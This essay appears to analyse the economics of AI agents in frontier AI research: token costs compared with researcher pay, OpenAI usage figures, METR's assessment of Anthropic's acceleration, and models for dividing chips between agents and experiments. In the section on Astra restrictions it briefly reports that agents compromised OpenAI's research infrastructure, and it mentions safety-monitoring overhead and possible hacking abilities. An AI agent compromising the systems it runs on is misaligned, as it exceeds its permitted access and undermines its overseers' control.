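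The reported cryptography costs may be similarly incomplete. After its first two results, Anthropic extended the search to other ciphers and found several more attacks, some of them only small improvements. It has not published the cost of the whole search. The $100,000 per result figure applies to the two strongest attacks, so it is a poor guide to the likely cost of the next one.

Researchers also choose problems that suit agents. Wen and colleagues needed a problem with a numerical score, and they picked models small enough to train in under two hours. Agents can try hundreds of ideas under those conditions, but not if each test takes weeks on thousands of chips, as some questions about frontier models might require.

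Most of the reported costs exclude staff time. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their test hard to cheat on, and Chen and colleagues inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand for every benchmark they considered. Neither team reported how many hours this took. Both teams released their tests and software, so later projects of the same kind should need less of this work.

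Omissions can also make agents look more expensive than they are. Anthropic calculated the cost of its cryptography work at list prices, which may be well above its own costs.

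## Records from inside AI companies

AI companies can count what their whole research staff spends on agents, including on failed attempts and work that nobody writes up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released some of these records in 2026. Each company decides what to publish and measures different things, so their figures are hard to compare.

### What OpenAI's researchers use

In September 2026, OpenAI reported how much its researchers use agents, and it published an update, *The jagged frontier*, in November. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. The dollar figures are based on list prices for tokens.

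| 2026 | Median researcher, per day | Heavy users, per day | Agent runtime per researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late March | $14 | not given | under 1 workday |
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 (top tenth) | 3.1 workdays |
| October | $2,400 | up to about $23,000 | 5.7 workdays |

The March figure comes from the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The $23,000 figure comes from Udinmwen (2026), in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of … research tasks*. Udinmwen attributes it to "top researchers", who may not be the same group as the top tenth in August.

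Agent use grew unevenly. On a chart that Simon Willison described, the median researcher's use stayed at about $150 to $165 a day from June into July, then climbed to about $600 in late August. Emberson fitted a trend to the recent figures in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, and the fourfold rise from mid-August to October matches it. Growth at that rate has to stop soon, because another year of it would bring the median researcher's use to almost $10 million a day.

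Researchers are using more expensive tokens, and also far more of them. Johnston and colleagues found that the median OpenAI researcher generated over 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. For employees in legal roles, the increase was 13-fold.

Runtime is the total time that agents spend working, and an agent-workday is eight hours of runtime. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that 3.1 agent-workdays are 24.8 hours of runtime, spread over several agents working at once, including helpers that other agents start. By October, over two thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran at least four agents at once at their daily peak. An hour of runtime may produce much more or much less than an hour of a person's work.

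These figures give a rough minimum price for an agent-hour. In August, the top tenth of researchers each used at least $7,000 a day, and the next 40% at least $600. Even if the rest used nothing, the average was at least $940 a day per researcher, or $38 per hour of runtime. Chen and colleagues paid far less for inference in their safety study, about $4 an hour. The agents in that study may have spent more of their time waiting for training runs to finish.

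The price of an agent-hour probably rose in the autumn. From mid-August to October, the dollar value of the median researcher's use quadrupled, while average runtime less than doubled. Researchers may have switched to a more expensive model or used each agent more intensively. The typical researcher may also have been catching up with the heaviest users, which would raise the median faster than the total.

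### Tokens compared with pay

The table below shows the annual total for 230 working days and for every day of the year, assuming that daily use stays constant.

| Daily use at list prices | 230 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|
| $600 (median, August) | $138,000 | $219,000 |
| $2,400 (median, October) | $552,000 | $876,000 |
| $7,000 (top tenth, August) | $1.6 million | $2.6 million |
| $23,000 (heaviest users, October) | $5.3 million | $8.4 million |

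A researcher who works 230 eight-hour days a year would earn $276,000 at $150 an hour, the rate Anthropic paid the human researchers in its safety study. A year of tokens at the median researcher's October usage would cost twice that. Leading AI companies often pay researchers far more, much of it in shares. If a researcher costs the company $1 million a year, the tokens would add about 55% to that cost.

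Most companies spend far less than this. The research firm Gartner projects that token costs could exceed the average developer's salary by 2028, according to ITPro. The median OpenAI researcher's token costs had already exceeded that salary by October 2026, at least at list prices.

A cost ratio has to account for how much human work the tokens replace, which dividing the token bill by a salary leaves out. The Rundown AI reports on an OpenAI survey that comes closer to such a ratio. OpenAI asked 101 people how much of their team they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents, and the median answer was 40%.

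Suppose a team of ten would give up four people to keep agents for the other six. At $2,400 each, the six use $14,400 of tokens a day. The agents are the better deal if the four people together cost the company more than that, which is $3,600 each per day, or about $830,000 each per year. If they cost less, the company would get more for its money from the people, assuming it pays list price for tokens and can find people to hire.

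This calculation relies on opinions about a hypothetical choice, and it assumes that the team would lose the four people for the same three months. But it suggests that OpenAI's agents were not extremely cheap for what they added. A 3% cost ratio, like the one for METR's software tasks, would make the choice between agents and people obvious.

### Why list prices may mislead

List prices can overstate what the tokens cost OpenAI. If producing them costs a quarter of what customers pay, the median researcher's tokens cost $138,000 a year at October's rate, half the pay of someone who earns $150 an hour. The quarter is only a guess, since OpenAI does not publish the share, and it excludes the value of other uses for the chips.

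List prices can also change while the work stays the same. OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of GPT-5.6 Terra by 20% on the same day. A researcher who used $600 of Luna's tokens a day before the cut would use $120 a day after it for the same work. OpenAI also sells a fast mode for GPT-5.6 Sol, which runs up to 2.5 times as fast and gives equally good answers at twice the standard price. Switching to it doubles a researcher's bill for the same number of tokens.

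Token prices in the wider market fell while OpenAI's use grew. ITPro cites an index that shows the price of a million tokens falling from over $2 in June to $0.99 in early September. If the models OpenAI's researchers used got cheaper at the same rate, their token use grew by about twice the factor shown in the dollar figures.

The daily figures cover inference only. When an agent starts a trial training run, the chips for that run come out of a different budget. Experiments made up most of the bill in METR's NanoGPT test, so the full cost of OpenAI's agents could be several times the cost of their tokens. Some of OpenAI's experiments would have taken place without agents, though, and the company has not published enough to separate them.

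### How often the agents succeed

Agents became much more reliable during 2026. The table shows the share of delegated tasks that OpenAI's agents completed without human help, and the average number of attempts a success would take if every attempt were equally likely to succeed.

| Human time for the task | Success, March | Success, October | Attempts per success, March | Attempts per success, October |
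|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 4.3 | 2.2 |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 7.7 | 2.9 |

If an attempt used the same number of tokens in both months, the cost of completing a two-to-four-hour task halved, and the cost of completing a longer one fell by almost two thirds. But researchers also changed what they delegated. They may have learned which tasks agents are good at, which would raise the success rate even if the agents had not improved.

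Success rates also vary by type of work. According to Udinmwen, agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but only 25% of complex coding tasks for inference software. If every attempt cost the same, each success on the inference tasks would cost about three times as much as a successful check. The difference matters for takeoff because better inference software lets the same chips run more agents.

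According to the September report, people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks from the previous six months. An AI model judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with unclear outcomes. If agents fail more often on those tasks, the published success rates are too high.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, meaning a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In interviews for the November report, its researchers were less impressed by the agents' judgment. They complained about "AI slop" and said that the ideas they discussed behind GPT-6 Astra had come from people. But they said that OpenAI's agent Codex had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra about pretraining,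 the first and largest stage of training. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay better than agents at coming up with ideas.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) addresses whether Anthropic's models are getting better faster, which none of OpenAI's figures measures for its own models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to 2.5 full-time employees spent eleven weeks at the company. The team held about fifteen interviews and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

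METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models strengthen the case for a lasting change. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7x to 1.9x. From the public models alone, one could still argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace.

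The interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. An index also needs an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, because a gain from 80% to 90% on one benchmark might be a bigger step than a gain from 40% to 50% on another. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1x to 2.9x under different assumptions, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

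When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. Most of the METR team settled on about 2x for well-specified tasks, but said that 1.3x or 3x would not have surprised them. They also relied on evidence that METR cannot publish.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

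METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. If progress became 1.9 times as fast, AI assistance alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast, since 80% of the 0.9 increase is about 0.7. With the 1.4x estimate, the same calculation gives 1.3 times. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

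Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025, so the 80% applies to the pace in October 2026, not the whole year before it.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic's faster progress in late 2025 may instead have been a one-time boost from training reasoning models with large amounts of reinforcement learning. Progress at OpenAI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when the company began using this method, and agents were not good enough at the time to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but they show a similar one in late 2025.

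This fits METR's view of late 2025, and the public data cannot rule it out for 2026. A new training method would raise the rate of progress once, while better agents should keep raising it. nostalgebraist reads Anthropic's scores as having risen in a roughly straight line since the change. But Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research as late as February 2026, so a further increase caused by agents would have had only a few months to appear.

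*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

### What Anthropic kept private

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report. It removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. These would have been especially useful for judging whether cost limits takeoff, because they bear on how much agents have improved efficiency and what still holds them back. Anthropic also dropped a planned check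 of how it divides its chips between safety research and making models more capable.

METR's high-level conclusions are its own, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning behind them. METR acknowledged this and also disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

During the same visit, METR was able to compare Anthropic's public and private statements. Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a speed-up of more than 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied 1.97x, and suggested that "roughly two" would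 have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### What researchers think of their own speed

Researchers' impressions suggest far larger gains. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October, staff said the company's most capable model made them about 12 times as fast on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticized Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report, citing the small sample, Anthropic's framing of the questions, and people's difficulty in judging such things.

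METR measured that difficulty in an early 2025 experiment, in which it assigned experienced open-source developers to do some tasks with AI tools and others without them. The developers took about 20% longer with AI, yet believed it had made them about 20% faster.

Those tools are now very old, but measuring the effect of newer ones has become harder. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain that a second experiment, begun in August 2025, did not give reliable results. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and they were probably the ones who gained most from it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up. When a developer has several agents working at once, nobody can say exactly how long each task took.

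### Google DeepMind's different answer

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report published in October 2026 on the model of that name, found no significant speed-up in progress at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab. As Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the lab's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the lab attributed to more computing power and organizational investment.

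By contrast, the headline of DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) reports that in late November the head of the lab, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis had written that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier AI lab.

An interview is weaker evidence than a measurement, and an executive has reasons to describe his lab's AI as powerful. Both statements could still be true. Agents may have become more useful in the weeks between them, or may have helped all along while other sources of progress slowed. METR's 1.4x estimate for all developers is also consistent with some companies speeding up much less than Anthropic.

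Google reports that its engineers had handed most of their coding to AI, but the lab's index kept rising at the same rate as before. This is a reason not to infer faster progress from AI's share of the code.

### Why more activity may bring little more progress

Agent hours, lines of code and experiments are inputs to research. The output is a more capable model, or an equally capable one that needs less computation. OpenAI warns that the pace of progress probably won't rise as fast as its measures of activity.

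Runtime is the weakest of these measures. An agent that spends eight hours on a hopeless approach adds as much runtime as one that spends eight hours on a useful result. If OpenAI made its agents twice as fast and gave them the same work, runtime would fall by half.

The number of experiments is a closer measure of progress, but researchers usually run the most promising ones first. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they try far more. Suppose a team used to run 10 experiments a month, and 20% of them led to an improvement, for two improvements a month. With agents it runs 40, but the extra 30 have only a 5% chance each because they test ideas the team had passed over before. They add 1.5 improvements, for a total of 3.5, so running four times as many experiments produces 75% more improvements.

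Even that assumes four times as many chips for experiments, or much smaller experiments. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing power had also grown a lot since 2025, so some of the increase would probably have happened without agents.

A few of OpenAI's records show that agents have removed delays. Several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers fix problems with their experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped its sessions so that it could improve its systems instead. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical help also declined. These changes free skilled people's time, though OpenAI has not estimated how much faster its models improve as a result.

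### Anthropic's eightfold rise in code

Anthropic says that handing more of AI development to AI is speeding up its work. Its most debated figure is that the average contributor added eight times as much code per day to its shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Coding is only part of research, so this does not mean eight times as much research.

A simple economic model can turn the rise in code into an estimate of how much more each researcher gets done. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that the value of their work is

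**value = √(code × other work)**

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, value rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. This formula sets the elasticity of substitution between code and other work at 1. The actual elasticity might be lower if extra code is of little use without more thinking and planning, or higher if researchers can replace careful thought with quick trials.

For other elasticities, let *u* be how many times faster coding has become per hour, and *σ* the elasticity. If researchers divide their time in the best way, then

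**researcher speed-up = (½ × u^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))**

**rise in code = u^σ ÷ (researcher speed-up)^(σ−1)**

Setting the rise in code to eight gives these results:

| Elasticity between code and other work | Speed-up in coding per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.7x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.8x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.9x |

The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, coding must have become extremely fast to explain the eightfold rise in code, which leaves researchers plenty of time for everything else. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend most of their day coding, so a smaller gain per hour is enough to explain the rise.

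The result is much more sensitive to what the extra code is worth. AI tends to write longer programs for the same job. In METR's early-2025 experiment, ten developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a rough central estimate of 1.8. Easier coding also encourages people to build things they would never have bothered to write by hand, such as extra charts and single-use tools. If the new code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be, and half of what remains is nearly worthless, the real increase is about 2.7-fold, which has a square root of 1.6.

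Speeding up researchers speeds up a company's progress by a smaller factor. In Greenblatt's model of labor and compute, making researchers 2.8 times as fast makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, and making them 1.6 times as fast makes it 1.3 times as fast. An eightfold rise in code can therefore come with a fairly small gain in speed. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had not come close to doubling its overall pace of progress, and that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgment.

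There are also reasons to think the higher estimate is closer. Code per person was already 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the next two quarters. Longer programs cannot easily explain that growth, because AI would have to have become far wordier in six months. The model also assumes that agents help only with code, although they now analyze results and monitor training runs as well.

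On the other hand, the model assumes that researchers divide their time in the best way, and they may not. Writing code with an agent can be more fun than planning an experiment, and managers can easily count lines of code. AI may also speed up unimportant code much more than the code for a large training run, which people still review carefully. Anthropic could at least measure padding in the code directly, by having a model cut samples of old and new code to the fewest lines that do the same job.

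## How companies divide compute between experiments and agents

A chip that is running an agent can't run an experiment at the same time. When an AI company with a fixed stock of chips runs an agent, it therefore gives up the best experiment it could have run on the same chips.

OpenAI's agents used at least $38 of tokens per hour of runtime in August, at list prices. Renting an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in October, so $38 would pay for about 14 hours on one chip. A record NanoGPT speedrun takes less than two minutes on eight H100s, so an hour of agent time costs as much as about 50 of those training runs. But $38 would pay for only 50 seconds of a trial run on 1,000 chips.

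A company that can rent as many chips as it wants gives up only money when it runs an agent. If it can't get more chips, it also gives up whatever else those chips could have done. If the next-best experiment is worth $10 per chip-hour to the company and an agent's work is worth $6, the company loses $4 of value for every chip-hour it gives to the agent instead of the experiment, even though the agent's work is worth more than the $2.74 rent. People don't need chips to think, so a chip shortage makes human researchers more attractive relative to agents.

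### What company accounts show

No leading AI company has published how it divides its chips between agents and experiments. What is public is mostly the division between research and development (R&D), which includes all training, and inference for customers. These figures come from Epoch AI, which relied on press reports for OpenAI and Anthropic and on stock-market filings for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai:

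| Company and period | R&D compute | Inference for customers | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about $9 billion (projected) | roughly the same | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

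The even split for OpenAI in 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which also puts the company's planned compute spending for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the 2025 figure. That implies about $17 billion in 2025, half of which is close to the projected $9 billion. The Energy Mag's *OpenAI’s Spending Reportedly Hit $34 Billion in 2025 as AI Race Intensified* (2026) gives a much larger figure, citing audited accounts that show about $19 billion of R&D spending. R&D in company accounts normally includes staff pay, so this doesn't necessarily conflict with the $9 billion, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much of the $19 billion went to chips.

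Sources seem to disagree about how much of OpenAI's R&D compute goes to experiments. Press reports gave $1 billion for research and $3 billion for training in 2024, a ratio of 1 to 3. But the $1 billion was only part of the research cost, because OpenAI was spreading that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the figure to $2 billion, which makes the ratio 2 to 3. What OpenAI counts as training is also unknown, but the $3 billion probably includes many runs that tested ideas or produced models the company never released.

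Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final training runs separately. For GPT-4.5, the largest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the geometric means of those ranges gives roughly $390 million. For the other models, it estimated the amount of computation and converted that into a cost. The final runs together cost about $500 million, or 10% of spending on R&D compute. If only final runs count as training, the ratio of research to training is about 9 to 1, although research here includes generating training data as well as running experiments.

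Final training runs also take a minority of R&D compute spending at some companies other than OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated their share at 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. They expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because those companies can copy what works. The estimate for MiniMax fits that expectation but the one for Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Denain and Wu also point out that chips sit idle more often during experiments than during final runs, while people fix bugs or wait for results, so experiments make up a smaller share of computation than of spending.

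More recent figures are bigger but less detailed. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing costs, including infrastructure, at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, but doesn't break them down.

A rough estimate for OpenAI's agents assumes that the research organization has 2,000 people, a number OpenAI has not confirmed, and that they each average $3,000 of tokens a day, somewhat above October's median. A year of that use would cost $2.2 billion at list prices, or about 4% of the $50 billion. If the tokens cost OpenAI a quarter of the list price to produce, agents would take only about 1%. Experiments therefore probably still use far more chips than agents do, even after the huge growth in agent use during 2026.

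Companies also need chips to monitor their agents. OpenAI's safety monitoring adds a 20% compute overhead, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. If this overhead applies to research agents, each agent takes 20% more compute away from experiments than it uses to generate its own tokens.

### The division in AI 2027

The best-known forecast of how the division will change is part of AI 2027, a scenario from April 2025 in which AI overtakes the best human researchers during 2027. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, assumed these shares for the leading company's compute:

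| Use | 2024 | 2026 | Early 2027 | Late 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 20% | 27% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 6% | 14% | 35% |
| Running research agents | 1% | 4% | 6% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| Monitoring | 2% | 2% | 3% | 4% |

The agents' share stops growing at 6% just as agents become better than people. Dean reasons that research labor would be plentiful by then and experiment compute scarce, so giving agents more chips would worsen the shortage. But 6% still supports many more agents, because the company has more chips and its best model gets smaller. The company runs 300,000 copies in early 2027 and 600,000 by the end of the year, each almost twice as fast as the earlier ones.

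Dean calls these shares "a best guess not an informed forecast". The 2024 column differs greatly from Epoch AI's accounts. Epoch AI attributes about two thirds of OpenAI's compute spending to R&D other than final training runs, while Dean assigns 4% to experiments. Much of the gap comes from how the categories are defined. Dean's training category includes attempts to scale up to the next generation of models, and Dean counts the generation of training data separately. The totals for all R&D are closer, at 65% for Dean and 74% for Epoch AI.

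So the 4% is not a good starting point for estimating how many experiments a company could run. The forecast is more useful for its trend. As agents improve, Dean expects the company to go from using about 2.3 times as much compute for experiments as for agents in early 2027 to 5.8 times as much at the end of the year.

### The best split of a fixed budget

Whether a company should respond to cheaper agents in this way depends on the elasticity of substitution. The standard formula for two inputs with a constant elasticity σ is

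**progress = (w × A^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−w) × E^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))**

Here *A* is the amount of agent work, *E* is the amount of experimentation, and *w* is a weight between 0 and 1 for how much agent work matters. Let *a* be the number of chips per unit of agent work, and *e* the number per unit of experimentation. The company wants the most progress from a fixed number of chips.

1. One more unit of agent work adds progress in proportion to w × A^(−1/σ). One more unit of experimentation adds progress in proportion to (1−w) × E^(−1/σ).
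2. Dividing the first by *a* and the second by *e* gives the progress from one more chip in each use. If one is higher, the company gains by moving a chip there, so at the best split they are equal.
3. Solving that equation for the ratio of the two inputs gives A/E = (w/(1−w))^σ × (e/a)^σ.
4. Multiplying both sides by a/e turns amounts of work into numbers of chips:

**chips for agents ÷ chips for experiments = (w/(1−w))^σ × (a/e)^(1−σ)**

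If σ is 1, the exponent on the last term is zero, so the split doesn't depend on what agents cost. (The formula for progress then becomes A^w × E^(1−w).) With the weights in Greenblatt's model, a company whose agents did all the labor would then always give them 55% of these chips. As agents get cheaper, their share shrinks if σ is below 1 and grows if σ is above 1.

Suppose a company divides its chips equally between agents and experiments, and then the cost of agent work falls tenfold. The ratio of agent chips to experiment chips changes by a factor of 10^(σ−1), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls from 1 to 0.32, and agents get 24% of the chips (0.32/1.32). If σ is 2, the ratio rises to 10, and agents get 91% (10/11).

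| Elasticity | Agents' share of chips | Agent work | Experiments | Progress at the best split | Progress if the split stays equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 4.8x | 1.5x | 2.3x | 1.8x |
| 1 | 50% | 10x | 1x | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 2 | 91% | 18x | 0.2x | 5.5x | 4.3x |

If agent work takes a tenth as much compute as before, a company with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 uses more of it, but less than ten times as much, because there wouldn't be enough experiments for ten times as many agents to design and interpret. It moves some of the freed compute to experiments. Even if agent work took no compute and every chip ran experiments, progress would be only four times as fast as at the start. At an elasticity of 2, progress has no such limit, and the company cuts its experiments by four fifths because agents can make up for most of what those experiments would have shown.

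The calculation assumes that agents do all the labor. As long as people do much of it, a company can also respond to cheaper agents by changing how it uses its staff, so the effect on experiments may be smaller. The calculation also leaves out customers. A company can move chips from customer inference to research, as Dean expects, but then it gives up revenue that could have paid for more chips.

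### Why rising agent spending does not reveal the elasticity

With this formula, it seems easy to measure the elasticity by tracking how the agents' share changes as agents get cheaper. OpenAI's spending on agents has risen sharply, which might look like evidence that agents are good substitutes for experiments.

The main reason researchers used agents more is that agents had become able to do more of their work. The median OpenAI researcher's token use, at list prices, rose about 170-fold between March and October 2026. The fall in the price of agents was far too small to explain that increase. According to the headline figures in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a given amount of compute could run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. If agents and experiments started with equal shares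 of compute, a change of that size would move the agents' share to 43% at an elasticity of 0.5, or to 64% at an elasticity of 2.

New abilities can make complements look like substitutes. Suppose the true elasticity is 0.5, and agents can at first do so little that their weight *w* is 0.1. If a unit of agent work takes as many chips as a unit of experiments, the best split gives agents 25% of the compute. Over the next year, the chips needed per unit of agent work fall by a factor of ten, and agents learn enough new skills to raise *w* to 0.9. The best split now gives them 49%. Someone who saw only the fall in chips per unit and the change in shares would conclude that the elasticity was about 1.5. Without the new skills, agents' share would have fallen to about 10%.

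Agents may also be replacing people. If a company spends money on tokens instead of hiring engineers, its agent budget grows without any cut to experiments. That would be evidence about how well agents substitute for people, which is a different elasticity from the one between agents and experiments.

Dean's forecast shows both patterns. Between 2024 and 2026, the ratio of chips used for agents to chips used for experiments rises from a quarter to two thirds, as agents first become useful. During 2027 it falls from 43% to 17%. If the cost of a given amount of research work fell tenfold over that period, counting the gains from greater ability, this fall would fit an elasticity of about 0.6. If the cost fell a hundredfold, the elasticity would be about 0.8. These elasticities only describe Dean's assumptions, but both are below one, so agents and experiments are complements in the forecast.

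To measure the elasticity directly, a researcher would need a change in the price or supply of agents that was unrelated to their abilities. A company could create one by randomly giving some teams a larger token budget and others a larger experiment budget, and could then compare the teams' results.

### OpenAI's restrictions on Astra

An episode at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 comes fairly close to such a test, though it involved different models rather than agents and experiments. On July 20, after agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service it used for training and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. On August 7, it found early evidence that Astra might have critical hacking abilities and required researchers to use Astra only in more secure environments.

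Over the following week, the number of chips allotted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number allotted to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models started the week with about a quarter of these chips and that the total fell by about 2%.

In this episode, OpenAI's researchers reported finding other work for the freed chips, which shows that they had uses ready for almost any chip that became available. OpenAI concluded that compute stays valuable and flexible when new controls arrive. This supports the idea that running an agent leaves less compute for experiments, because there are no idle chips to replace the ones it uses.

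That week is much weaker evidence about the elasticity. The figures cover only reinforcement learning, so they would not show chips that moved between training and agents. They also don't show how valuable the substitute work was. Researchers may have switched to experiments that were almost as good, or to ones they would otherwise have skipped. The week was also unusual, since most of the Astra runs between July 20 and August 6 were tests of the new safety measures.

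### How much a researcher's experiments cost

Agents can look cheap or expensive depending on how many chips each researcher uses for experiments. Participants in an online forum argued about this when Claude 3.5 Sonnet was among the best coding models. One side expected cheap, fast agents to greatly speed up research labor. The other thought that a shortage of chips already limited research, and that agents would worsen the shortage by using chips that could have run experiments.

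The first side answered with a calculation. Suppose a researcher manages 50 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each writes 70 tokens a second but is active only a quarter of the time, because it spends the rest waiting for experiments. At $15 per million tokens written, they cost

**50 × 70 × ¼ × 31.5 million seconds a year × $0.000015 ≈ $414,000 a year**

Running 50 agents for a researcher costs about as much as an engineer's salary. If the researcher also has 2,000 chips for experiments, at $2 an hour each, those chips cost $35 million a year, about 85 times as much as the agents. The company could pay for all 50 agents by giving up about 24 of the 2,000 chips.

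A skeptic instead assumed that the company spends only as much on experiments as on agents. Each of the 50 agents then gets about $8,000 a year for chips, enough to rent one H100 at about $1.22 an hour for the 18 hours a day the agent spends waiting. The skeptic asked whether 50 unreliable researchers with one chip each would achieve more than a few excellent ones sharing tens of thousands of chips. The reply was that a company would instead spend at least five times as much on experiments as on agents.

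Both calculations need updating. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher uses $876,000 of tokens a year, and the heaviest users about $8.4 million. The $35 million for experiments also looks high for an average researcher. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If half were for R&D and 2,000 people shared that half, each would have about 440, which would cost $7.6 million a year at $2 per H100 per hour. The median researcher's tokens would then cost 11% as much as the experiments, rather than about 1%. OpenAI has added many chips since, so the true percentage is probably lower than 11%. But agents now cost enough to matter, and for the heaviest users they may cost as much as the experiments.

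A more serious objection is that companies already keep their chips busy around the clock, so they couldn't run ten times as many experiments even if agents let researchers design that many. The skeptics added that if a lack of engineers were holding research back, the companies could have afforded to hire more. OpenAI's experience in August fits the claim about busy chips, and OpenAI expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks shrink.

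Extra labor can still be useful. Agents can rewrite an experiment to need less computation, find a bug before a large run starts, or stop a run that is clearly failing, which frees chips for other experiments. If agents halve the computation an average experiment needs, the same chips can run twice as many. A company can also give more of its chips to its best researchers once agents have taken over the coding that used to slow them down. A company that doesn't want another thousand human engineers, who are expensive and take time to train, might still gain a lot from agents that work ten times as fast for very little money.

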